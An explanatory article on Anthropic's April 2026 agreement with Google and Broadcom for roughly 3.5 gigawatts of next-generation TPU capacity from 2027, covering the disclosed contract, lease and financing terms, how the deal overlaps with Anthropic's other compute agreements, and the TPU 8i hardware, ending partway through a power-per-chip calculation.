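# Anthropic's 3.5-gigawatt expansion of Google TPU capacity from 2027

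## What did Anthropic, Google and Broadcom agree in April 2026?

On 6 April 2026, Anthropic and Broadcom each announced an agreement between the two companies and Google on AI computing capacity. Starting in 2027, Anthropic is to receive several gigawatts of computing capacity that uses Google-designed chips, about 3.5 gigawatts of it through Broadcom. Anthropic called this its largest computing commitment so far. The companies published few other details that day. Most emerged in October and November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its contracts to investors.

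Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. It is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, defines that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI. Google also builds AI models, rents computers to other firms through Google Cloud, and has invested in Anthropic. Broadcom makes networking equipment and develops custom chips with customers, including Google.

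The chip is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which devotes most of its circuitry to multiplying large grids of numbers, the operation that takes up most of a current AI model's computing time. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) do the same work with a more general design. Google long kept TPUs for its own products and for cloud customers. On the day of the announcement, Reuters reported that demand for chips of this sort had surged as businesses looked for alternatives to Nvidia's expensive processors. Large models need many thousands of chips working together, so the chips are delivered in racks, which are cabinets that also hold networking and cooling equipment. Broadcom calls a custom chip an XPU, so the same hardware can appear as a TPU in one document and an XPU in another.

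### Why the deal is counted in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Developers, utilities and AI companies use power as a shared measure of computing capacity, partly because chips of different makes and generations vary too much in speed for a chip count to be very useful. Power also takes the longest to arrange, since a grid connection or a gas plant can take years while chips arrive in months. And a site's electricity supply stays fixed when its owner replaces the hardware.

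Equipment that drew 3.5 gigawatts continuously for a year would use about 31 terawatt-hours (3.5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours), which is about as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. Actual consumption would be lower because machines idle some of the time.

Gigawatts are an imprecise measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations per watt. A gigawatt of 2027 hardware can do much more computing than a gigawatt of 2023 hardware, so nobody can convert 3.5 gigawatts into an amount of computing without knowing which chip will be used. Both companies wrote of "next-generation" TPUs and did not name the model.

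It is also unclear whether the 3.5 gigawatts refers to the power available to the computers alone, which engineers call critical IT load, or to the power of the whole sites. A site needs more power than its computers do because cooling uses electricity and transformers lose some. The ratio of total site power to IT load, called power usage effectiveness, is mostly between 1.1 and 1.4 at modern sites. At a ratio of 1.2, a critical IT load of 3.5 gigawatts would require 3.5 × 1.2 = 4.2 gigawatts across the sites. If 3.5 gigawatts is instead the total site power, only 3.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.9 gigawatts, reaches the computers. Neither company stated which it meant. Critical IT load is the more natural inference, because Broadcom wrote of "compute capacity" and sells racks, not buildings.

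### The two announcements

Anthropic (2026) announced the agreement in a short post on its website for customers and the general public. Broadcom announced it in a filing with the US securities regulator, Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), signed by its chief executive, Hock Tan. Listed American companies use an 8-K to report events to investors between their regular accounts, and a misleading one exposes the company to legal action. The filing's three sentences about Anthropic appear under the heading "Other Events", which is for news that a company chooses to report and doesn't require it to describe contract terms.

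| | Anthropic's post | Broadcom's filing |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | "multiple gigawatts" | "approximately 3.5 gigawatts", as part of the multiple gigawatts |
| Start | 2027, as an expectation | 2027 |
| End | no date | no date for Anthropic's capacity |
| Route | an agreement with Google and Broadcom | access "through Broadcom" |
| Location | "vast majority" in the United States | no mention |
| Conditions | none | Anthropic's commercial success; talks with partners still open |
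| Price | none | none |

The headline figure of 3.5 gigawatts comes from Broadcom and does not appear in Anthropic's post. Broadcom described it as part of a larger amount of TPU capacity that Anthropic had committed to, but neither company gave the total or said how the rest would be supplied. The word "over" in heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* is therefore accurate. Tom's Hardware added that the new capacity comes on top of the one gigawatt due in 2026 under an earlier agreement with Google Cloud.

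"Starting in 2027" is the date for the first machines only. Neither company published a schedule for the last ones, and neither text implies that all 3.5 gigawatts will be running by the end of 2027.

In Anthropic's post, Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, presented the purchase as a response to demand. Run-rate revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. Anthropic also tied the American sites to its November 2025 promise to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States. It described the deal as an expansion of that promise but gave no dollar figure for the deal itself.

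Broadcom gave no price either, and Reuters reported that day that the companies had not disclosed financial terms. An amount became public in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cited the prospectus's figure of $125.2 billion in rent, before interest, over a five-year lease. The prospectus's 33 exhibits included Anthropic's contracts with Broadcom, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out the price of each pod (a large group of connected chips).

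### What Broadcom held back from promising

Anthropic's post contains no conditions, but Broadcom told its shareholders about two. One is that Anthropic's use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

That could mean that the contract lets Anthropic take less if its business shrinks. Or Broadcom may only have been warning its shareholders that a customer with falling sales might not be able to pay, whatever it has signed. The sentence doesn't settle this, because it contains no revenue threshold or test of success. The second reading seems more likely, because one sentence earlier Broadcom had described the capacity as "committed by Anthropic", which would be a strong way to describe an option. Anthropic's prospectus also supports this reading. In it, Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately,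 according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story from 1 October 2026.

Broadcom also disclosed that the parties were still "in discussions with certain operational and financial partners", which it did not name. Operational partners are presumably the firms that build and run data centers, and financial partners the lenders who fund hardware before it earns revenue. If so, the three companies had settled in April who would supply and use the machines, but had not yet secured all the data center space or financing. That is a large gap for a project of several gigawatts, and Anthropic's post did not disclose it.

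Rijo found among the exhibits an agreement between Anthropic and Broadcom that took effect on 31 March 2026, six days before the announcement. It lets Anthropic cover the quarterly fees for its leased equipment by issuing notes, a form of debt, to Broadcom instead of paying cash. KSL adds that in April Anthropic deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Broadcom had therefore already agreed to lend to its customer when it told investors that talks with financial partners were continuing. Outside financing came more than six months later, on 26 October, with the arrangement that EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026) describes.

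### The agreements that run to 2031

Broadcom's filing first describes two agreements between Broadcom and Google, which readers have often confused with the Anthropic deal. Under the Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply custom TPUs for Google's future chip generations. Under the Supply Assurance Agreement, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031". Anthropic is not a party to either agreement. The filing's paragraph about Anthropic comes after the one on these agreements, begins with the word "Separately", and gives a start date but no end date.

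Several summaries nevertheless applied the 2031 date to Anthropic's deal. InterCapital's table of Anthropic's compute commitments lists the TPU deal's term as 2027 to 2031. *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027*, a brief market note, places Anthropic's capacity under the Supply Assurance Agreement. Nothing in the filing supports this. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* treats the agreements as separate, as does Tom's Hardware.

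The lease terms that emerged later do not fit the date either. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years. A lease that begins in 2027 would therefore end in 2032, and racks that arrive after 2027 would stay longer still. The years 2028 to 2031 do appear in the prospectus, but for additional TPU compute. Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic gave only an estimate for this compute and left it out of its table of commitments. Forlini reads those years as when the additional capacity starts, not how long a contract lasts.

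The phrase "through up to 2031" comes at the end of a sentence that covers both of Google's agreements. Reuters applied it to both, though on a strict reading it may apply only to the supply of components. The phrase also makes 2031 the latest end date, whereas heise online reported that the cooperation lasts until "at least" 2031, which would make it the earliest.

The Google agreements matter to Anthropic indirectly, although they do not reserve any chips for it. They make it likely that Broadcom will still be developing TPUs and supplying rack parts while Anthropic takes delivery. CRN reports that Hock Tan told investors in March that Broadcom expected even stronger demand from Google's next generations of TPU in 2027 and beyond.

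### Renting from Google Cloud and leasing through Broadcom

Anthropic already used TPUs before April 2026, as a Google Cloud customer. In a cloud rental, Google owns the chips, keeps them in data centers it controls, and powers, cools and repairs them. The customer connects over a network and pays to use a set number of chips for a set time. It needs no building or electricity contract of its own, because Google's price includes those costs.

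The customer gives up control in return. Google decides where to put the machines and when to replace them, and if capacity runs short, it has to choose between its customers and its own AI products. Anthropic names this risk in its prospectus, quoted by Forlini, warning that cloud suppliers that also compete with it could "prioritize their own compute needs". Such suppliers could also learn about Anthropic's business from the computing it buys.

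Under a rack lease, by contrast, a lessor buys complete racks and hands them over for a fixed term in return for regular rent. Anthropic then has the machines to itself, but somebody has to provide a building with enough power and run it. Anthropic calls this approach Anthropic Direct. According to Global Data Center Hub's account of the prospectus, the company leases chips directly and has partners operate dedicated facilities for it, committing to the buildings early and to the chips later. A lease payment therefore doesn't cover the same things as a cloud bill of the same size, which includes the building and the electricity. With leased racks, Anthropic has to arrange and pay for those separately.

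In April it was hard to tell which of these the companies had agreed on. Anthropic wrote that the partnership deepened its existing work with Google Cloud, but did not mention a lease. The next day, DataCenterNews' *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal with Google, Broadcom* (2026) accordingly reported that the capacity, including the 3.5 gigawatts, would come through Google Cloud. Broadcom's phrase "through Broadcom" was only weak evidence of a different arrangement.

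The prospectus and its exhibits show that the Broadcom part is a lease. Anthropic published a chip lease among its contracts, and Rijo reports that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under it. KSL likewise describes the relationship as covering supply, leasing and finance, in contrast to Anthropic's dealings with partners such as Amazon, which mainly provide cloud infrastructure and distribution. This evidence does not cover the rest of the "multiple gigawatts", which may well be ordinary cloud capacity.

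Google's role in the Broadcom route is the least clear. Google designs the TPU and is a party to the April agreement, so presumably it consents to Broadcom supplying the chips to Anthropic and receives some payment. Neither announcement gives details of this arrangement.

Accounts also differ on who leases the compute to Anthropic. Forlini says it is the partners that secure the sites and manage the data centers. Rijo, working from the contracts, names Broadcom, and the contracts are the better evidence on this point. For the racks funded by the October financing, a company formed for the purpose, which Epoch AI identifies as AI XPV Platform, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic.

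## How do the 3.5 gigawatts relate to Anthropic's other compute agreements?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic made agreements with at least ten compute suppliers. News reports often add the published figures together, although some of the figures describe the same machines and others mix minimum and maximum payments. The TPU figures are the most confusing because five different ones are in circulation.

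### Which TPU figures overlap

| | October 2025 plan | Broadcom rack orders | 3.5 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom rack orders, 2025 | probably overlap | | | |
| 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | separate | separate | | |
| 5 gigawatts, spring 2026 | probably separate | probably separate | probably overlap | |
| Further TPUs, 2028 to 2031 | separate | separate | probably separate | unclear |

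In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google Cloud to as many as one million TPUs. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that more than one gigawatt of capacity under this agreement is due in 2026.

Two months later Hock Tan told Broadcom's investors that Anthropic was the customer behind a $10 billion order for complete racks of Ironwood, Google's newest TPU at the time. Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion of racks for delivery in late 2026. These racks probably count toward the 2026 gigawatt, since the dates match and $21 billion would pay for a large part of it. But the October announcement was about Google Cloud, and neither company explained how the $21 billion relates to the gigawatt.

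Tom's Hardware reported that the 3.5 gigawatts come on top of the 2026 capacity. Converge Digest also treats the April contract as separate, so the two figures can be added, for a total of about 4.5 gigawatts.

Adding the 5 gigawatts to the total would probably count the 3.5 gigawatts twice. The 5-gigawatt figure comes from Anthropic's statement on its Series H funding round of May and June 2026, which appears on the website of GIC, a Singapore state investment fund. Anthropic said it had signed agreements in the preceding weeks "with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity". The partners and the wording match the April announcement, and Broadcom had described its 3.5 gigawatts as part of a larger amount. The 5 gigawatts are therefore most likely the full size of the April deal, with the other 1.5 gigawatts coming by another route, presumably Google Cloud.

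A tally from September suggests that the 3.5 gigawatts are part of the 5. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers the deals since October 2025, and ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) gives their combined capacity as 14.8 gigawatts. The published figures for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, AMD, Nscale and Volta add up to about 14.6 gigawatts if the 5 includes the 3.5, and about 18.1 gigawatts if it doesn't. The Information is therefore very unlikely to have counted the two separately, unless it left out another large deal.

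*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed in its prospectus to buy additional TPU capacity from suppliers including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion. The final amount depends on how much capacity arrives, how it is deployed, the price, and certain deployment conditions.

The low end of that estimate is almost the same as the $125.2 billion in rent for the Broadcom lease, but Forlini lists the two separately. So did a draft of the prospectus, as Parekh (2026) summarised it in *AI* on 21 October, with more than $160 billion for Broadcom TPUs and up to $150 billion for capacity still in negotiation. The matching upper figure suggests that the item in negotiation was the 2028 to 2031 capacity. If so, Anthropic had not signed for that capacity when it reported the 5 gigawatts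 in spring, which points to separate deals. But the spring agreement may have been a framework whose later years the companies still had to price, so it remains unclear how far the 5 gigawatts and the 2028 to 2031 capacity overlap.

The $417 billion that Forlini describes as a compute deal Anthropic signed with various providers on 31 December 2025 is more likely the total of contracts Anthropic signed after that day. No other known agreement is anywhere near that size, and 31 December is the last day of Anthropic's financial year.

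### Google's cloud minimum

Anthropic also owes Google a minimum amount for cloud services under a contract that they signed in March 2026 and amended several times through October. The minimum was $111 billion in the draft prospectus, according to Parekh's summary, and about $114.5 billion in the public filing of 26 October, according to Zinner. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a minimum of $121.3 billion in the amended filing of 2 November. The figure was the same in the next amendment to the filing, of 10 November, which *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with the filings of Anthropic's suppliers. The amendments to the contract probably explain the increase.

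The contract runs from April 2026 to July 2033, so the minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays Google the difference, subject to certain adjustments. The 2028 to 2031 capacity comes on top of this minimum, and the rent for Broadcom's racks is a separate obligation.

The reported terms do not specify how many gigawatts the $121.3 billion covers. The money presumably pays for the Google Cloud part of the October plan and whatever share of the April capacity Google rents out itself. Zinner recalls an earlier report of a $200 billion commitment to Google Cloud over five years, but could not determine whether that commitment covered the same agreements.

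### Agreements with other suppliers

The spending column of this table mixes minimums, maximums and contract values, so the amounts cannot be added.

| Supplier | Chips | Gigawatts | Start | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip | up to 5 | May 2026 | at least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | up to 1, announced jointly with Nvidia | November 2026 | at least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 |
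| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | not stated | first deal May 2026 | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| AMD | MI450 GPUs | up to 2 | first half of 2027 | not stated |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | 0.46 | not stated | $45 billion over six years |
| Lambda | not stated | not stated | not stated | $34.9 billion or more |
| Akamai | not stated | not stated | not stated | about $11.6 billion over seven years |
| Volta | Nvidia GPUs | 0.13 | not stated | $10 billion over six years |

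Sean reports the minimums for Amazon and Microsoft from the amended prospectus. Both contracts are about as hard for Anthropic to leave as Google's. Anthropic can end them only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Microsoft's contract has also grown since November 2025, when the companies announced it at $30 billion, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon's contract covers up to 5 gigawatts over ten years, and Converge Digest expects nearly one gigawatt of Trainium chips to be running by the end of 2026.

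AMD's chips will arrive in racks of 72 GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The smaller suppliers are mostly "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI chips and little else. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, places Nscale's capacity at a single site, the Monarch Compute Campus. Volta launched a week before its deal became public, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. Forkast reports that Volta's hydro-powered capacity is in Norway.

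Some of this capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reviews the conditions in the November filing. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility, $34.9 billion of its commitment lapses. The AMD purchase depends on pricing, financing and other terms.

Dividing dollars by gigawatts in these rows gives misleading prices. The result is $22 billion per gigawatt over ten years for Amazon and about $98 billion per gigawatt over six years for Nscale. Much of the gap exists because Amazon's row lists a minimum dollar amount and a maximum capacity.

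SpaceX's contract matters most for the timing of the TPU deal. Anthropic first agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June, citing SpaceX's prospectus. Further deals have added to this, and Zinner expects payments of about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. But either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic would therefore pay the full $120.5 billion only if both agreements ran to the end.

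Anthropic has a reason to leave early. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable multi-year capacity. It plans to replace such purchases with cheaper long-term capacity as Anthropic Direct's dedicated data centers come online. Anthropic doesn't name the short-term supplier, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX $5.03 billion that quarter. Cape Fear Advisors assumes Anthropic would drop SpaceX first.

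If that is right, some of the 3.5 gigawatts will replace computing capacity Anthropic already has. The timing could be difficult, because the SpaceX agreements could end, with notice, by about the end of May 2027, and the TPU racks only start arriving that year. Delays to the new sites would give Anthropic a reason to keep paying SpaceX's higher prices.

### Was April's deal still the largest in December 2026?

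In April Anthropic called the TPU deal its "most significant compute commitment to date". Later that month it signed a deal with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts. That is more than the 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, and it would equal the whole deal with Google and Broadcom if that deal comes to 5 gigawatts.

The deal was still the largest in total dollars. The Broadcom rent of $125.2 billion, before interest, is slightly above Google's cloud minimum, SpaceX's maximum and Amazon's minimum. But Anthropic could end up spending more than the minimum with Google or Amazon. The 2028 to 2031 TPU capacity may also cost more, but so far that is only an estimate. The April announcement plausibly also covered the Google cloud contract from March, since Google was a party to the announcement. If it did, the package totals about $246.5 billion, far more than any other agreement.

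Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year ($3.1 billion a month), compared with about $25 billion a year to rent Broadcom's racks. But Anthropic can end its agreement with SpaceX in 2027, so the Broadcom lease is the larger commitment. On balance, the April description was still accurate in December, though only barely if the lease is counted alone.

### Why Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip

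Anthropic uses several kinds of chips mainly because supply is limited. According to The Information, demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's programming and office agents, surprised the company in 2026, and it scrambled to find capacity wherever it could. SiliconANGLE likewise explains the AMD purchase as a way around supply bottlenecks. A company that can use only one kind of chip has to wait when that chip sells out, which gives it less leverage when negotiating the price.

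Anthropic said in April that it uses several kinds of chips so it can "match workloads to the chips best suited for them" and make its service more resilient for customers. For example, one chip may have more memory, which helps with long documents, while another may do more calculations per dollar.

To do the matching, Anthropic wrote software it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". Forlini reports that the software assigns work across several cloud providers and four chip families (Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs). Anthropic says the software took years of investment, and that it lowers the company's costs and reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

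Such software can help most with inference, which means answering users' requests. These requests are largely independent, so the software can send each one to any group of chips that has a copy of the model and spare capacity. If TPUs are busy or a data center fails, the next request can go to Trainium.

Training is harder to move. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, and engineers divide the model among them to suit their memory and network. Amazon, for example, connects 64 Trainium chips into one unit with 6 terabytes of shared memory. Anthropic can choose where to start a run, but moving a half-finished one to TPUs would mean dividing the model up again and retuning the code.

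Each chip family also needs its own low-level code. AMD and other chipmakers supply compilers, which convert a customer's model into a form their chips can run, but engineers still have to tune the result for speed and check that the model behaves the same on every chip. A fourth chip family therefore gives Anthropic more bargaining power but adds to its engineering work.

### How much Anthropic still depends on Google

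Google sells computing to Anthropic, owns part of the company, buys its models, and competes with it through Gemini. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that what Google, Amazon and Microsoft learn about its business and computing needs "could inform their competitive strategies". These suppliers could also serve themselves first in a shortage.

Using several kinds of chips gives Anthropic some protection if one supplier has an outage or delivers late, because it can move inference elsewhere if it has spare machines. But Google's share is too large for the other suppliers to replace quickly. If the 3.5 gigawatts are part of the 5, TPUs make up about 6 of the 14.8 gigawatts in The Information's tally, or roughly 40 percent.

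Anthropic would also owe Google the $121.3 billion even if it moved every request from TPUs to Trainium. Its software lets it move work between chips, but the minimum payments take away much of the financial benefit of doing so.

Leasing racks through Broadcom makes Anthropic less dependent on Google in one respect, because Google cannot reassign those machines to Gemini. But Google still designs the chip, and its decisions about future TPUs determine what Anthropic can lease next. Google will make those decisions with its own models in mind. The leased racks also depend on other companies' finances. Anthropic's amended prospectus adds a warning that some suppliers and partners need outside financing or credit support, without which contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

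Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for sales. Their marketplaces, where customers buy Claude as part of their cloud service, brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google runs one of the three large marketplaces, but the 48 percent is not broken down by company. Running Claude on other chips would not replace the customers who buy through these marketplaces.

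Google has reason to treat Anthropic well, because it earns money from the cloud contract and gains when its Anthropic shares rise in value. Those shares carry no vote, and the agreements limit Google's stake to 14.99 percent unless Google waives the cap. But Google could cope with a dissatisfied Anthropic far more easily than Anthropic could replace 6 gigawatts of TPUs. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 4 percent of the yearly revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A refusal to supply would breach the contract, so likelier risks include late deliveries or less favourable terms for the next generation of chips.

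Anthropic has begun work on its own chip, a plan it confirmed in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, 鲍's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Anthropic hired Amir Salek, who built Google's custom chip business from 2013 and led the first seven generations of the TPU, to assemble the design team. Anthropic also plans to design hardware with Samsung and has placed a first order of about $250 million with Fractile, a British chip startup. A new AI chip usually takes several years to go from design to mass production, so Anthropic's own chip is unlikely to replace many TPUs before the end of the decade.

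## What hardware will be delivered, and how much computing is it?

The racks Anthropic receives in 2027 will most likely contain Google's TPU 8i, an eighth-generation chip intended mainly for inference. With 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, Anthropic would have roughly 1.8 to 2.9 million chips. The companies gave no chip count in April, so this estimate combines Google's specifications with what Broadcom later told investors.

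### Which chip "next-generation" means

When the companies announced the deal on 6 April 2026, Google's newest TPU was Ironwood, the seventh generation. Broadcom described the capacity as "next generation TPU-based", which suggested a newer chip. On 22 April, Google introduced the eighth generation, which consists of two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat expected both to be generally available later in 2026, in time for deliveries in 2027.

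In Broadcom's earnings call of 2 September 2026, Hock Tan said he expected Anthropic to deploy 1 gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026 and another 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i in 2027, according to StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He didn't refer to the April deal, but it is fairly safe to infer that its 3.5 gigawatts are part of those 5, because the customer, supplier and starting year all match.

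Tan described all 5 gigawatts as Broadcom's business with Anthropic, but the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic reported in spring looked like 3.5 through Broadcom plus 1.5 rented from Google Cloud. Either Broadcom's share grew after April, or Tan included chips that Google buys from Broadcom and rents to Anthropic.

Racks delivered later may contain a different chip. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* product page lists a TPU 8i Max as "coming soon", with double the 8i's computing speed and memory bandwidth. Broadcom is also developing later TPU generations with Google.

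| | Ironwood | TPU 8i | TPU 8t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | training and inference | inference | training |
| Peak speed, 8-bit numbers | 4.6 petaflops | about 5.05 (inferred) | about 6.3 (inferred) |
| Peak speed, 4-bit numbers | no native support | 10.1 petaflops | 12.6 petaflops |
| High-bandwidth memory | 192 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB (inferred) | 384 MB | 128 MB |
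| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 active | 9,600 |
| Power per chip | about 1.1 kW (calculated) | not published | not published |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The eighth-generation figures come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Ironwood's speed figure comes from Google's slides for the Hot Chips engineering conference (2025), and its memory figure comes from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces major computing boost with Ironwood chip, new hypercomputer upgrades*.

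The two speed rows matter because Google's comparisons mix 4-bit and 8-bit speeds. A chip can usually do twice as many calculations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, but with less precision. Google advertises a TPU 8t pod as nearly three times as fast as an Ironwood pod, but that compares 121 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) at 4 bits with 42.5 exaflops at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the TPU 8t pod is about 1.4 times as fast.

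The difference is larger for TPU 8i. If its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, as Google's description of the 8t implies, each chip is only about 10 percent faster than an Ironwood at the same precision. The 8i has 50 percent more high-bandwidth memory than Ironwood and three times as much on-chip memory. Gupta and Mugazambi say the 8i delivers up to 80 percent more inference per dollar.

### How a TPU pod works

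An AI model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying these tables by the user's input. A TPU does this in its matrix multiply unit. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes Ironwood's unit as a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell holds one weight, multiplies it by the inputs flowing in from the grid's edge, and adds the result to a running sum that passes from cell to cell. The finished result leaves on the far side. The grid does 65,536 multiplications per clock tick without fetching anything from memory in between.

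Part of a grid this large sits idle when a table doesn't fill it. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, uses tables 128 numbers wide in the part of the model that relates words to each other, so at most half of the grid does useful work there. Anthropic can choose dimensions for Claude that suit the TPU, but it also has to run the same model on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips.

The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports six stacks on TPU 8t and eight on TPU 8i. TPU 8i, the inference chip, needs more because a model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each token. The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the matrix units are often idle. Serving many users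 together lets the chips use each read for all of them, but the system then needs more memory to store the intermediate results from every user's conversation.

A single chip doesn't have enough memory for a large model. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1,000 GB, so it needs at least four TPU 8i chips for the weights alone, and storing conversations takes more memory. The chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly, so Google links them directly to each other instead of sending the data through ordinary processors.

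An Ironwood rack holds 64 chips wired as a 4 by 4 by 4 cube, with each chip linked to six neighbours. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) counts 64 links on circuit boards, 80 copper cables and 96 optical fibres per rack. The fibres lead out of the cube's six faces and either connect to other racks or loop back to the opposite face. These loops turn each row of chips into a ring, a layout called a torus, which halves the longest distance a message has to travel. A full Ironwood pod has 144 racks.

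The fibres run through optical circuit switches, which use mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. This lets an operator join any set of racks in the building into one machine. If a chip fails, the switches can replace its rack with a spare within seconds, and the job restarts from its last saved state. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) says the switches also speed up installation, because Google can bring a pod into use rack by rack.

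TPU 8i has a different layout, called Boardfly. Each board has four chips, eight boards form a group, and 36 groups form a pod of 1,152 chips. Gupta and Mugazambi compare its longest route with that of a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips. In the torus, a message may have to cross half of each ring, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps, while Boardfly needs at most seven. Shorter routes help with "mixture of experts" models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model. Those parts can be on any chip in the pod, so the longest routes matter more than the links between neighbours.

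Large pods help training because the chips have to combine their results after every step, and slow links leave them waiting. Before such systems existed, engineers whose model didn't fit on one server of eight GPUs had to split it into stages, each passing its results to the next. A TPU 8t pod connects 9,600 chips over fast links and has two petabytes of shared memory. Nvidia's standard large rack connects 72 GPUs this way. For serving, a large pod can spread a model's experts across more chips, so each chip has fewer weights to read.

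However, *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that the benefit of bigger pods shrinks as groups approach about 8,000 chips, because a group that size more often has a broken part. At the time, Google's customers could choose groups of up to 2,048 chips.

If Anthropic gets TPU 8i, its largest tightly linked unit will have 1,024 active chips, about a ninth of an Ironwood pod. That is more than enough to serve a large model. Vahdat notes that the 8i and 8t can each handle both training and serving, and a training run can span several pods over the slower data center network. But Google built the 8t for the largest training runs, and Tan's schedule for Anthropic doesn't include it.

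### From gigawatts to chips and operations

The calculation starts with Ironwood, because Google hasn't published the power of the newer chips. insideHPC's *Google Launches 'Ironwood' 7th Gen TPU* (2025) gives nearly 10 megawatts for a pod of 9,216 chips:

10,000 kilowatts ÷ 9,216 chips ≈ 1.09 kilowatts per chip

Since this is the power of a whole linked pod, it presumably includes each chip's share of the host processors and networking.

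The figure of 1.09 kilowatts per chip is consistent with Anthropic's October 2025 plan for up to one million TPUs and more than a gigawatt in 2026. One million chips at that power would need 1.09 gigawatts.

Prices provide another check. Patel and colleagues put Anthropic's first order at 400,000 Ironwoods for about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip. A gigawatt can power about 920,000 chips at 1.09 kilowatts each, which would cost $23 billion at that price. That is within the range Tan gave in September for Broadcom's sales, $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt.

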